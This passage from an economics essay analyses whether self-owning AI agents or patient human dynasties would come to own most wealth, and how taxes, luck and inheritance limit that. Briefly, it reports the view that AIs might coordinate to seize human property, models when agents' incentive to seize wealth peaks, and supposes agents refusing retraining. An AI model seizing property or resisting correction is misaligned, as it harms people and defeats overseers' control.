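| Agents consume nothing | 3 points | 153 |
| Agents earn 1 point more | 3.5 points | 131 |
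| Agents earn 5 points more | 7.5 points | 61 |

As before, the starting share matters least. Agents that begin with a tenth as much wealth need only about 92 more years to reach the same share. Earning one percentage point more has the same effect as consuming one percentage point less, but agents' consumption cannot fall below zero, so reducing it can widen the gap in growth rates to 3 points at most. An advantage in returns has no such limit, and a proportional advantage adds more percentage points when returns are higher. If agents' returns were always a tenth higher than people's, the shares would be equal after 153 years if people earned 5%, and after 37 years if people earned 100%.

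AI agents might not earn higher returns than human investors. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument in which everyone has about equally good AI investment advisers, so every existing fortune grows at the same rate. The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, expects the best returns to go to AIs that someone has directed to seek them, and concludes that AIs would end up with all the capital if the law let them own it. But an AI that invests well for a human client makes the client richer, so AIs would pull ahead only if they kept their best opportunities for themselves or charged clients for them.

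### Wealth that leaks to new owners

Such charges could matter more than anything in the table. If agents earned a yearly profit equal to 0.5% of human wealth from managing it, the shares would be equal after 63 years instead of 184. Agents that started with nothing would need only two years longer. While people own nearly everything, even a small fraction of their wealth is a large income for the agents. But competition between managers might push the profit close to zero.

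Beren (2024) argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that leaks of this kind are unavoidable. During the Industrial Revolution, landowning aristocrats held most of the capital and controlled politics, but they lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years, peacefully in many countries. Growth was fastest in railways and factories, which were new forms of capital. Many industrialists began with a small loan and expanded using their own profits, so outsiders had little chance to buy a share. Even today, nobody can invest in every start-up. Investors also know less about a new business than its founders do, so they can't set terms that capture all of its gains.

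If humans lost 1% of their wealth in each round of growth, their share would halve after 69 rounds. Beren expects rounds to be shorter when the economy grows faster. If so, rapid growth would speed up the loss, though it does not in the two-owner example.

Beren says it is essentially impossible for the original owners to keep their position unless they capture 100% of new value. This overlooks money that agents would pay to humans, for instance to rent land. If 1% of human wealth passed to agents each year, 0.25% of the agents' wealth passed back, and both groups otherwise saved at the same rate, the human share would settle at 20%. The aristocrats also lost ground to people who could already own property. AI agents generally cannot, and Beren sees little direct economic incentive to create independent ones. He proposes preventing populations of AI agents that can copy and support themselves.

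### When a smaller share is a real loss

In the two-owner example, human wealth falls in absolute terms whenever the return is below 3%. Even if the return started much higher, it could fall below that level because, as with Hanson's funds, owners who reinvest nearly everything would push it down towards the economy's growth rate. If agents consumed 0.5% of their wealth each year and the economy grew at 2% a year, the return would settle near 2.5%. People who kept consuming 3% of their wealth would then see it shrink by about 0.5% a year. If the economy kept growing faster than 2.5% a year, their wealth would grow indefinitely.

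Even then, they could afford less and less of anything whose supply cannot grow. If the price of land rises as fast as total wealth, then at a 20% return it eventually rises by nearly 19.5% a year, while human fortunes grow by 17%. Each year, people could then afford less land but more of everything that machines make.

People's political influence may shrink in the same way. Suppose people and agents spend the same fraction of their wealth on lobbying, and each side's influence is proportional to what it spends. After 184 years at a 5% return, people would spend 40 times as much as at the start, but their share of influence would have fallen from 99% to 50%. Zvi would gladly accept a thousand times his present wealth even if others owned galaxies, but he takes seriously the worry that enough wealth turns into power.

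People could also lose influence without losing any wealth. The essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that once AI replaces labour, societies have less incentive to care about people. This could happen even if people still owned 99% of everything. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel suggest that people who are useless for production could keep a say in government, because the power to cause destruction may remain widespread. A reader replied in a comment that biological weapons threaten humans far more than they threaten a state run by machines, and that such a state would treat people as a danger if they could use these weapons.

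The third risk is that AIs take people's property. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, the host describes a future in which AI systems do practically all the work and people live on income from land and companies, within a property system they share with the AIs. Zvi accepts that sharing this system would give AIs a stake in the law, but expects them eventually to coordinate to take human property while respecting each other's. He points out that groups with much of a society's wealth but little power have often had their property taken.

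AI agents would have the strongest incentive to seize human wealth at the start, when they owned little. Agents that owned 1% of all wealth could multiply their holdings a hundredfold by seizing the rest. Agents that owned half would only double theirs, and agents that owned 99% would gain about 1%. But their ability to seize wealth would probably grow with their share, so the danger might peak when they owned an intermediate share.

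Not everyone sees a peaceful decline as a loss. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* considers human disempowerment likely but not necessarily bad, and thinks the distress it causes comes from strong loyalty to the human species.

### What it would cost to keep the share

If returns were equal, people could hold their share at 99% by consuming as small a fraction of their wealth as the agents do. They would have to cut their annual consumption immediately from 3% of their wealth to 0.5%, a reduction of five-sixths. As their wealth grew, their consumption would return to its old level in about nine years at a 20% return, or about 40 years at a 5% return. At any return, their consumption would take about 72 years to catch up with what it would have been without the cut.

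An AI-managed fund could reinvest for people by putting money wherever self-owning agents put theirs and paying out no more than 0.5% a year, even if its beneficiaries asked for more. Fees would have to be very low, because a 1% annual fee would be twice the maximum payout. The beneficiaries would also need some way to check AI managers that understood the investments far better than they did. Beren expects human owners to lose practical control of AI-run businesses well before they lose formal ownership.

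A billionaire could easily cut their consumption by five-sixths, while someone who lives on a small pension could not. But not everyone would have to make this cut. Suppose people who own 10% of all wealth consume 0.5% of theirs a year, while everyone else goes on consuming 3%. The thrifty people keep pace with the agents, so they always own ten times as much as the agents do. The human share then falls to about 91% and stays there, but most people's part of it shrinks towards zero.

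### Trammell and Patel on human dynasties

Thrifty families of this kind are the winners in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, which Trammell and Patel published in December 2025. The title refers to *Capital in the Twenty-first Century* (2013), in which Piketty argued that without strong redistribution, inequality tends to grow until a shock such as a large war reduces it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but is probably right about an automated future.

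Trammell and Patel base their argument on a change in the capital share, the part of total income that goes to owners of capital instead of workers. In developed countries it has historically been between 20% and 40%. When capital per worker doubles, the capital share rises only if wages less than double relative to the return on capital. Historically, wages have tended to more than double relative to that return, because workers become more valuable when they have more machines to use. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the American economy. Accumulation by the rich has therefore tended to correct itself by lowering the capital share. They compare it with well owners in a desert who all dig more wells and earn less in total because the price of water falls so far.

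Under full automation, adding machines no longer raises wages, so capital's share of income rises towards 100% as machines accumulate. In the formula Y = AK + BL, output (Y) is the sum of what machines (K) and workers (L) produce. If the capital share starts at a third, it reaches 50% after one doubling of the number of machines, 94% after five and 99.8% after ten.

Restrepo (2025) also finds that labour's share of income converges to zero once computers can do all economically valuable work. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* adds that the income goes to hardware, such as chips and robots. Software can be copied to all the hardware available, so hardware becomes the scarce input and the share of income paid for AI software also tends to zero. This would favour owners of data centres over owners of AI models. But all these models assume that machines can do everything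 essential, so their agreement is not evidence that machines will. Trammell and Ho (2026) are more cautious in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, writing that the capital share may greatly increase even if many well-paid jobs remain.

#### How unequal incomes could become

Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If wages disappeared and everyone's wealth earned the same return, income would become as unequal as wealth.

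Trammell and Patel expect income to become more unequal than that, because poorer people tend to own assets that would gain less from automation. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. Real estate, mostly their own homes, makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to an automated economy. Company shares should benefit much more. The richest 1% of households own 54% of the public shares that American households hold, and the poorest half own 1%. Trammell and Patel calculate that the Gini coefficient for shares is well over 0.9, and they use 0.95 to illustrate where the coefficient for income might settle. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

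After full automation, inequality would stop widening if everyone

- faced the same tax rate,
- suffered no shocks to their wealth,
- saved the same fraction of their income, and
- earned the same return.

If every fortune grew by the same percentage each year, nobody's share of wealth would change. Trammell and Patel expect fortunes to grow at different rates, because rich people have historically saved more than poor people and can invest in private companies that are closed to small savers. These companies' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

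The second condition matters more than it may seem to. Trammell and Patel mostly discuss shocks that break up large fortunes, such as wars and heirs who spend everything, but luck can also create them. If everyone started with equal wealth and each person's yearly growth varied independently by about 20 percentage points, the Gini coefficient for wealth would reach about 0.84 after a century, even with equal saving and equal average returns.

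Without wages, an heir who spent the family fortune could never rebuild it. Trammell and Patel therefore expect wealthy families to restrict their descendants' choices more often, for instance through trusts that limit spending. In their account, the eventual owners are the people who start out richest, save the most, take risks roughly as the Kelly rule recommends, and are best able to commit themselves and their heirs to this behaviour. In his summary of the essay on Trammell's site, Patel describes these owners as descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors and says they would control all the galaxies.

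#### Two separate claims

All of these winners are human. A few dynasties could come to own most human wealth without AI agents coming to own more than humans, and the reverse is also possible. If no agents owned themselves, the dynasties could own nearly everything. If agents did own themselves and saved more than everyone else, all the dynasties, including the richest, would end up with a negligible share of total wealth.

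Zvi lists continued human ownership among the essay's unstated assumptions, and he finds it odd that Trammell and Patel consider charitable trusts, but not AIs, as a growing source of capital. This is a fair criticism of their forecast, but their mathematics does not depend on what kind of owner is saving. An AI agent that saved more than every dynasty would increase its share of wealth in the same way.

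The two processes can even have opposite effects on inequality among people. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* describes a "dual human–TAI economy" (TAI is transformative AI), in which people and AI systems both accumulate capital and the human share gradually vanishes. Incomes among people may become more equal again because people keep working with their own machines in a separate, relatively stagnant economy. The human share vanishes because people's capital stays in that economy. If they could rent their machines to the AI economy at the going rate, they would lose share only if they consumed more than the AI systems.

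### A race to save before automation

People might not keep consuming at their present rate if they expected automation to make everyone's economic position permanent. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models households that expect AI to replace all human labour but don't know when. When it does, the income that workers used to earn goes to whoever controls the AI labour. In the main version of the model, each household permanently receives control of AI labour in proportion to its wealth on the day of the replacement.

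Every household therefore has an extra reason to hold capital before automation arrives. Suppose a household has capital of 100 and would receive AI labour worth 200. One more unit of capital would increase that allocation by 1%, which is worth 2. If there is a 4% chance that automation arrives next year, the expected gain is 0.08 (ignoring attitudes to risk), which adds 8 percentage points to the ordinary return on capital. If that return is 3%, the household would be willing to borrow at up to 11% to buy more capital. Interest rates can thus rise far above the ordinary return.

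Maresca calculated the effect using two sets of forecasts for when such AI will arrive, one based on the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's estimates and the other on predictions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The one-year interest rate starts at 9.85% under the Cotra forecasts and 16.34% under the Metaculus ones, compared with about 3% when wealth has no effect on who gets the AI labour. Giving the rich a stronger advantage raises these rates only slightly. Even if the allocation of AI labour rises with the fourth power of wealth, so that a household 10% richer than another receives 46% more, the rates are only about 11% and 19%.

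Households in the model start by saving about 80% of the economy's output, a rate Maresca admits is extreme. They all have the same wealth and beliefs, so they save the same amount and none gets ahead. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, since every household would be better off if they all agreed to save less. Maresca notes that most real households probably don't share these forecasters' expectations, so the rates are what might result if such expectations spread.

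One objection to the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma is that savings also pay for useful capital, including the data centres that AI runs on. The model partly accounts for this, because extra capital raises output. But it fixes both the amount of AI labour and the probability that automation arrives in any given year. If more saving brought automation forward or led to more AI workers, households could all gain from it, even though none gained relative to the others.

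This objection also weakens the prediction about interest rates. Households in the model race because they get only one chance to acquire AI labour. If they could keep building AI workers afterwards, a household that had saved too little could buy some later, so it would give up less for an early lead. Maresca acknowledges that households could instead accumulate AI labour through investment, but leaves that version to future research.

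## Economic limits on selection for reinvestment

In Maresca's model, households compete to hold as much capital as possible when automation arrives. Whether the winners' lead grows afterwards depends on the share equation, in which an owner's share of wealth grows at s × r minus the average growth rate of all wealth. Several things can keep that difference small: newcomers without wealth, wasteful managers, taxes, falling returns, owners who feel they have enough wealth, luck, changes of habit, and shortages of land and energy. Full automation would remove some of these limits, but it would bring on shortages of land and energy sooner.

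### Falling returns

As long as machines need workers, returns fall as capital accumulates. How fast they fall depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which firms increase their machines per worker when wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines. Economists call capital and labour substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. As capital accumulates, capital's share of income rises if the two are substitutes and falls if they are complements. The textbook formula used earlier has a σ of 1.

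The machine from the first section yields 15 a year and loses 5 to wear and tear, so its return is 10%. The table shows what happens if capital doubles while the workforce and technology stay the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Return on capital (10% before) | Capital share (33% before) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −2.7% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 20% |
| 0.87 | 3.7% | 31% |
| 1 | 4.4% | 33% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 41% |

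Most of the evidence puts σ below 1. Trammell and Patel cite *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020), which reviews 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and puts the long-run value between 0.45 and 0.87.

A second review, *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021), suggests that even this range may be too high. It collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies, with an average of 0.9. Noisy data produce some estimates that are much too high and others much too low, and if researchers publish mainly the high ones, the published average is too high. Correcting for this lowered the average to 0.5. Giving more weight to the methods that Gechert and colleagues consider best lowered it to 0.3, with an upper limit of about 0.6.

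The reviews disagree about why estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor vary so much. Knoblach and colleagues attribute the variation mainly to different assumptions about technical progress, but Gechert and colleagues found that these assumptions had little systematic effect. Both teams reject an elasticity of 1, and Piketty's account of the past requires one above 1.

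Trammell and Patel also point out that inventors mostly try to save labour, which suggests that workers are still the scarce input. If an economy had a hundred workers and a thousand robots that could do the same work, making the robots 1% more efficient would be worth ten times as much as doing the same for the workers, so inventors would have more reason to improve the robots.

In the share equation, a lower r shrinks the difference in how fast wealth grows for owners with different saving habits. With σ at 0.5, one doubling of capital would cut the saver's advantage in the first worked example from 4 percentage points a year to 0.16, and the saver would need about 2,900 years instead of 115 to go from 1% of all wealth to half. In practice, technical progress keeps pushing returns back up. Even when returns fall, impatient owners who adjust their saving to the return can still lose out.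 In Becker's economy, the most patient household still ends up with all the capital, although falling returns limit how much of the economy's income it receives.

Full automation removes this limit, at least until something other than labour runs short. The estimates of σ come from economies in which machines need people to build and run them, so they can't show what returns would be once machines built and ran themselves.

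### Owners who have had enough

In the June 2026 conversation on Patel's podcast, Trammell gave an example of an owner who always wants more capital: someone who hopes to explore the universe or enlarge his own brain. Such a person would spend his money on machines and what they make, so once he held most of the wealth, nearly all income would go to the owners of capital.

Imas doubted that people usually want wealth for its own sake and said that they accumulate it partly to win the admiration of their peers. He also argued that if most people have had enough of what capital produces, the return on capital falls, so the rich invest less and consume more.

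Earlier in the conversation, Patel had pointed out that some very rich people already behave like accumulators. Mark Zuckerberg could have Meta pay out its profits as dividends, but he keeps most of his wealth in its shares while the company builds data centres. Trammell later added that people might accumulate without loving wealth for its own sake. Some might be competing for political or religious influence, and utilitarians might want to create as many happy beings as possible.

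Imas is probably right that insatiable people are rare, but their rarity only delays selection, because the time an owner needs to reach a given share depends on the logarithm of its starting share. He did not reply to the suggestion that a few exceptions might be enough.

His point about returns is correct, but lower returns affect growth more than selection, because other owners also save less when returns fall. If those owners discount the future at 4% and have an aversion to uneven consumption (θ) of 1, the wealth of an accumulator who reinvests everything grows 4 percentage points faster than theirs, whatever the return.

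Satiation therefore stops selection only if it affects every owner. Automation might add owners that never have enough, even though it would not make people harder to satisfy. Patel's example is a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself and so always has a use for another solar system.

### Falling prices of machines

Returns can be low even when machines multiply quickly because, as Trammell pointed out on Patel's podcast, the price of machines can fall just as quickly. Standard models leave this out because they represent output as a single good that people can either consume or invest.

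Suppose one robot can turn into 100 within a year, while the number of ballet performances stays the same. The return is 9,900% measured in robots. But if the price of a robot in ballet tickets falls by 99% over the same year, the 100 robots are worth no more tickets than the first one was. An owner who wants to see ballet therefore gains nothing by waiting and may as well sell the robot now, while an owner who wants robots will reinvest.

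In the share equation, r has to include the change in price. If an owner's machines multiply by 1.5 in a year while their price falls by 30%, her wealth rises by only 5%. The price falls equally for every owner of similar machines, so heavy reinvestors still get richer relative to other machine owners. They may get poorer relative to people who own things machines can't make more of, such as land.

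Moore's law is the long-running fall in the cost of computing. Trammell offered a pessimistic description of it, in which the value of computation halves every 18 months because people run out of uses for it. New uses can reverse this decline. Patel said that an H100, a chip used for AI, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier because better models had made each chip more useful.

Trammell expects new uses to keep appearing. He imagines an economist in medieval Mongolia who assumed people would soon have all the horses, yogurt and tents they wanted and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented other things to buy. Full automation would push machine prices down faster, so new uses would have to appear faster to keep returns high.

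### Unequal returns

The worked examples mostly gave everyone the same return. In *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth*, Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues (2020) found large differences in returns between real investors. They studied 12 years of tax records for all taxpayers in Norway. The records list assets as well as income because Norway has a wealth tax. The average return after inflation, weighted by wealth, was 3.8% a year, with a standard deviation of 8.6 percentage points.

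Some of this variation came from luck, risk and wealth. But even after allowing for wealth and the kinds of assets people held, lasting differences between individuals had a standard deviation of about 5 points. Some people persistently earned more even on insured bank deposits, where extra risk can't explain the difference.

These differences are large compared with the effect of saving. At a return of 3.8%, an owner who reinvests everything grows 3.8 points faster than one who reinvests nothing. An investor who permanently earns 5 points more than average has a bigger advantage than that over an average investor who saves just as much. The comparison is rough, since the lasting differences in returns may not be the same for large and small fortunes, but it suggests that selection in Norway could favour skilled investors at least as strongly as heavy savers.

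Richer people also earned higher returns. The average return rose by 18 percentage points before tax, and by 10 after tax, between the 10th and 90th percentiles of wealth, partly because people in debt pay interest, which makes their returns negative. This difference concentrates wealth without favoring people who save more. If a rich family earns 8% and reinvests half of it, its wealth grows at 4%, while the wealth of a poorer family that earns 3% and reinvests all of it grows at 3%.

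Children's investment returns resemble their parents', but Fagereng and colleagues found that the children of the most successful investors tended to earn returns closer to the average. A family therefore can't count on passing on its full advantage.

If everyone had equally good AI advisers, much of the difference in skill would disappear. Trammell and Patel think an investor with private knowledge might still do better for a while, but old knowledge loses its value. Their example is the Knights Templar, who were big investors in their day but would not make especially good use of AI now. If returns became equal, reinvestment rates would decide more of the outcome, although richer owners might still be able to buy better advice.

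### Luck

Even a lasting advantage can take decades to show. Suppose a saver's wealth typically grows 2% a year faster than a rival's, but the ratio between their fortunes also varies at random by about 15% a year. After t years, the saver's typical lead (in logarithms) is 0.02 × t. The typical effect of luck is 0.15 × √t, which grows more slowly because good and bad years partly cancel. The two are equal when

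0.02t = 0.15√t, and therefore t = (0.15 ÷ 0.02)² ≈ 56 years.

If the two start with equal wealth, the saver has a 55% chance of being ahead after one year, 66% after ten years, 84% after 56 years and 98% after 225 years. Halving the advantage to 1% a year would quadruple the time needed to reach each of these probabilities.

Luck is much less likely to stop savers as a group from outgrowing other owners than to stop any one saver. If a thousand equally rich savers competed with a thousand equally rich rivals, and each owner's luck was independent, luck would at first change the ratio between the two groups' wealth by only about 0.5% a year. A growth advantage of 2% a year would outweigh the effect of luck within a month. Luck would still have a large effect on which savers ended up rich.

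Mistaken beliefs also take a long time to matter, as the earlier example of an investor who overestimates share returns showed. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, found that selection against mistaken beliefs is "excessively slow" with realistic numbers, and showed that a slight difference in preferences can let a mistaken investor dominate the market.

Full automation could shorten the time during which luck outweighs the saver's advantage, though it would not remove luck. If high returns widened that advantage to 20 percentage points a year and the random variation stayed at 15%, the advantage would outweigh luck in about seven months. Faster growth might also bring larger swings, which would lengthen that time.

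### Why new fortunes overtake old ones

Trammell and Patel note that a significant part of each year's growth comes from small new firms that expand very quickly, largely by taking customers from established ones. These firms are usually private while they grow fastest, so most of the gains go to founders, early employees and a few large investors. An heir who owns stock in the established firms earns less than the average return, so her share of total wealth falls even if she saves as much as everyone else.

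Fagereng and colleagues found that among people in Norway who were in the poorest tenth in 2004, private business owners had a 21% chance of reaching the richest tenth over the following 11 years, compared with 7% for everyone else. Some of these owners had borrowed heavily to build businesses that were already earning good returns, so they were not poor in the usual sense.

This turnover also underlies Patel's argument that Rockefeller's heirs do not own the economy because, without index funds, they could easily miss the few investments that grew most. Suppose a family began with 1% of all wealth but missed the new industries, so its fortune grew 3 percentage points a year more slowly than total wealth. After a century, its share would be about 0.05%.

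However, index funds would only have kept the Rockefeller heirs' share of the economy constant. To own the whole economy, they would also have had to save more than everyone else for generations.

Patel worries that owning a share of everything is becoming harder again, because more of the gains now go to private companies. Trammell is less concerned, since public companies still account for most of the value of American companies and AI might make it cheaper for firms to sell shares to the public.

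Trammell and Patel expect this turnover of fortunes to end once entrepreneurs are AI systems that existing owners can buy and leave to their heirs. This seems right if people own all such systems. If some AI systems owned themselves, they could overtake older fortunes, as human founders have done.

### Heirs and replacement models

Saving habits can change when wealth or control passes to someone new. In the share equation, an heir who spends more than the family's income makes s negative. Trammell and Patel cite research suggesting that around half of the money people leave is left only because they died sooner than they had planned for, so a lot of wealth is passed on without any plan to make it last.

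In *How Do Inheritances Shape Wealth Inequality?*, Nekoei and Seim (2023) found that the average Swedish heir uses up an inheritance within a decade, but that the inheritances of wealthy heirs remain intact. Wealthy heirs earned higher returns on what they inherited, but did not differ from other heirs in how they changed their spending or work. In an earlier version, Nekoei and Seim (2021) reported that inheritances therefore reduce inequality at first but increase it within ten years.

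The fortunes that matter most for selection are thus the least likely to disappear quickly. But a dynasty has to survive many heirs, and a decade covers only part of one heir's life. Suppose a family's wealth grows 2% a year faster than everyone else's, a relative gain of 82% over a 30-year generation, but an occasional heir loses nine-tenths of the fortune. If this happens in more than about one generation in four, the typical family becomes poorer relative to everyone else in the long run.

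An AI agent would not have to die and leave its money behind, but as long as developers control it, they can retrain it or replace it with a newer model, as Andon Labs plans to do with its shopkeeper Luna. Suppose a developer replaces an agent's model once a year and each new model has a 95% chance of keeping the old one's saving habit. The habit then has about a 0.3% chance of lasting the 115 years the saver needed at a 10% return, and about a 55% chance of lasting the 11.5 years needed at a 100% return.

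Replacing a model differs from replacing an heir in two ways that may help selection for reinvestment. First, the legal owner keeps the money when the model is replaced, so an owner who wants growth can test several models and install the one that reinvests most reliably. Second, the owner can write the saving rule into a company's charter or a trust, where it would remain in force however many times the model is replaced. Both methods require the owner, rather than the model, to remain committed to reinvesting.

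A self-owning agent could refuse to be retrained, and Trammell and Patel note that AI systems may be able to commit to a policy much more easily than people can. But refusing updates could lower the agent's return. An agent that kept an old model and reinvested all of a 10% return would grow more slowly than one that switched to a better model and reinvested only 90% of a 12% return. Full automation therefore does not guarantee stable saving habits, although they would not need to last as long if growth were faster.

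### Land and energy

Once machines can do all the work, growth can continue only while there is land, energy and material for more machines. About 5% of the world's income now goes to natural resources, according to Trammell and Patel. They expect this share to stay low for a long time. But they presume it would rise to 100% if technology approached its final limits and solar panels and robot factories filled the world.

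This limit could stop selection partway. People now use very roughly a ten-thousandth as much energy as reaches the Earth in sunlight, so suppose that total wealth can grow 10,000-fold before energy runs out. In the first worked example, a saver who began with 1% of all wealth would hold about 80% by then, while one who began with a millionth would hold only about 0.16%. The starting share therefore matters much more than it would if growth could continue indefinitely. Using less energy for each unit of wealth, or collecting energy in space, would give small savers more time.

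When all the land and energy has an owner, building more machines earns nothing, because no energy is left to power them. An owner can then expand only if others sell or lose what they have. Patient owners can still save their rents and buy land from impatient ones, so selection for saving continues as long as anyone is willing to sell. After that, owners' shares of land and energy change mainly when some lose property to theft, fraud or war.

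Defending property therefore becomes more valuable as growth slows. Suppose guards cost an owner a fifth of its income and prevent the loss of 2% of its wealth each year. At a 100% return, the guards reduce growth by 20 percentage points to save 2, so owners without guards grow faster. At a 5% return, they reduce growth by only 1 point to save the same 2. In this example, selection starts to favour guarded owners when returns fall below 10%. Full automation could bring this change sooner, because an economy that doubled every year would grow 10,000-fold in about 13 years.

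## Taxes, payout rules and competition among states

A tax can stop selection for reinvestment if it falls more heavily on the owners whose wealth grows fastest. In the earlier example of people and self-owning AI agents, the agents' wealth grew 2.5 percentage points a year faster because they consumed less of it. An extra yearly tax of 2.5% of the agents' wealth removes this gap. If people own 99% of all wealth when the tax begins, they keep that share for as long as the state can collect the tax.

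This assumes that people consume the revenue. If the state uses it to buy assets for them, and they treat those assets like the rest of their wealth, human wealth also grows faster. Even a tax below 2.5% then has a lasting effect, because the human share settles at

human share = tax rate ÷ gap in growth rates.

With a tax of 1%, the human share levels off at 40%. If people consumed the revenue from the same tax, their share would fall towards zero.

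Some owners would respond to a tax by consuming less. A wealth tax slows an owner's growth by the tax rate divided by θ, the owner's aversion to uneven consumption, according to the growth formula used earlier. If the agents had a θ of 2, the state would need a 5% wealth tax to slow their growth by 2.5 percentage points. An agent that already reinvests everything has no consumption to cut, so the tax slows its growth by the full tax rate.

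### Taxing owners who don't consume

Trammell and Patel argue that if automation makes capital the source of nearly all income, a highly progressive global tax on capital or its income will be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. A flat tax would not be enough, because it would leave the differences in growth rates unchanged.

They accept that the tax would slow growth. Today, lower saving makes an economy poorer, but technical progress still sets its long-run growth rate. Under full automation, saving drives growth. If every owner discounts the future at 2% a year, has a θ of 1 and earns a 20% annual return, the economy grows at 18% a year. An annual tax of 5% on all capital cuts this to 13% if people consume the proceeds.

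A tax on consumption would avoid that problem, because it makes consumption equally expensive in every year and so gives nobody a reason to consume earlier. But Trammell and Patel point out that capital would still become completely concentrated in the long run. An agent that reinvested everything would never pay the tax. Zvi similarly thinks that AIs do not consume in the relevant sense, and concludes that taxing consumption would speed up the loss of human power.

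Trammell and Patel particularly favour taxes on large inheritances. People tend to care less about their heirs' consumption than about their own, so taxing bequests should do less to discourage saving than taxing the living. An inheritance tax would not reach an AI agent that never died, because the agent would leave no bequest.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, recommend different taxes at different stages. In the first stage, AI displaces most human labour but people still consume most output. Wage taxes then raise very little, and consumption taxes become the main source of revenue. In the second stage, autonomous AI systems absorb a growing share of output, so the state has to tax their capital directly.

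Korinek and Lockwood treat the second stage as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to take from a growing stock. A higher tax on AI capital raises human consumption now but leaves less capital to grow. In a simple version, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at around 4%.

A short calculation for people with a θ of 1 gives the same answer. Suppose the state takes the fraction τ of AI capital each year and people consume it. A higher τ raises their consumption at once but makes it grow more slowly. With a discount rate of ρ, the present value of their enjoyment is

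(ln τ) ÷ ρ − τ ÷ ρ² + terms that do not depend on τ.

This is highest when τ = ρ. The return on capital affects how fast consumption grows, but not the best tax rate.

A 4% tax would more than cancel the agents' 2.5-point advantage in the example above. But if the agents also earned returns 5 points higher than people's, the gap would widen to 7.5 points and the tax would be too small to close it. The tax that is best for human consumption can therefore still let the human share of wealth shrink.

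Taxing consumption first and AI capital later creates another difficulty. Consumption taxes do little to slow agents that reinvest, so by the time a state began to tax AI capital, the agents might own enough to resist. Korinek and Lockwood do recommend some preparation before the first stage, including public investment funds and broad ownership of AI companies. On Patel's podcast, Trammell similarly suggested that a government could use a broad tax to buy shares in AI companies and give them to everyone.

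### Whether workers would pay for it

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026) argues in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that a tax on capital would hurt the workers it is supposed to help. He assumes that people save only if they earn some minimum return after tax, perhaps 3–5% a year. If a tax pushes the return below that, they save less, and capital becomes scarcer until its return before tax has risen enough to cover the tax. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, so their wages fall. An agreement among all countries wouldn't prevent this, because savers anywhere can avoid the tax by not saving.

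The effect can be large enough to defeat the purpose of the tax. In the textbook economy used earlier, if savers require a return of 3%, a 1% yearly tax on capital eventually lowers wages by 5.7%, which costs workers 3.8% of the original output. The tax raises only 3.5% of the original output, so workers would be slightly worse off even if they received all of it.

Albrecht adds that the tax would hurt workers more if AI made it easier to substitute between workers and machines, as Trammell and Patel expect. In the example, raising the elasticity of substitution from 1 to 2 hardly changes the fall in wages, which becomes 5.3%. But firms give up more machines in response to the tax, so revenue drops to 3.0% of the original output and workers lose more overall.

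The day after Albrecht's essay appeared, Trammell and Patel added a clarification to theirs that bears on his objection. They explained that they were describing an economy in which capital is already abundant and production no longer needs workers. In the earlier formula for that economy, Y = AK + BL, each worker adds B to output regardless of the number of machines, so a tax on capital slows growth but cannot lower wages.

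The two sides are thus mostly describing different periods. Albrecht is writing about the decades in which machines still need workers, and he doubts that those decades will end, because rapid progress makes equipment obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers require a 3% return on top of that, each new machine must yield at least 33% a year, however many already exist, or accumulation stops. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, by contrast, argues that labour's share of income will probably approach zero eventually. Even if a few top entertainers kept that share higher, typical wages could still become a tiny fraction of output.

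Albrecht's objection is also weaker for a tax aimed at owners who reinvest everything. Such owners have no minimum return below which they start consuming, so they cannot avoid the tax by saving less. And if the state invests the revenue, the machines still get built, but people own them.

### Laws against endless accumulation

Governments have also limited accumulation without taxing it. Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797, left roughly £600,000 to trustees. They were to reinvest all the income until every son and grandson alive at his death had died, and then divide the fortune among a few male descendants. His family challenged the will, but the House of Lords upheld it in 1805.

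Parliament had already passed the Accumulations Act 1800 to stop others from copying Thellusson. The Act prevented most new trusts from accumulating income for more than 21 years after the founder's death. It did not apply to Thellusson's own trust, which continued until his last surviving grandson died in 1856. At 4% a year, £600,000 would have grown to about £6 million by then. But lawsuits and poor management had consumed most of the growth, and by the usual account the heirs received little more than the original sum.

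A self-owning AI fund could avoid the problem the Act addressed. The Act restricted what a dead person could order trustees to do, but a living owner could save as much as they liked. Because the fund would own its money outright, it would permanently be in the same position as a living owner. It might also save on trustees' fees, though people could still sue it.

Benjamin Franklin tried a modest version of such a plan. When he died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to lend to young tradesmen at 5% interest. He calculated that each fund would reach £131,000 after a century. The city could then spend £100,000 on public works and leave the rest to grow for another hundred years, which he expected to yield about £4 million. In 1990, Boston's fund held nearly $5 million and Philadelphia's about $2 million, both less than the roughly $18 million that £4 million was worth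 in Franklin's time.

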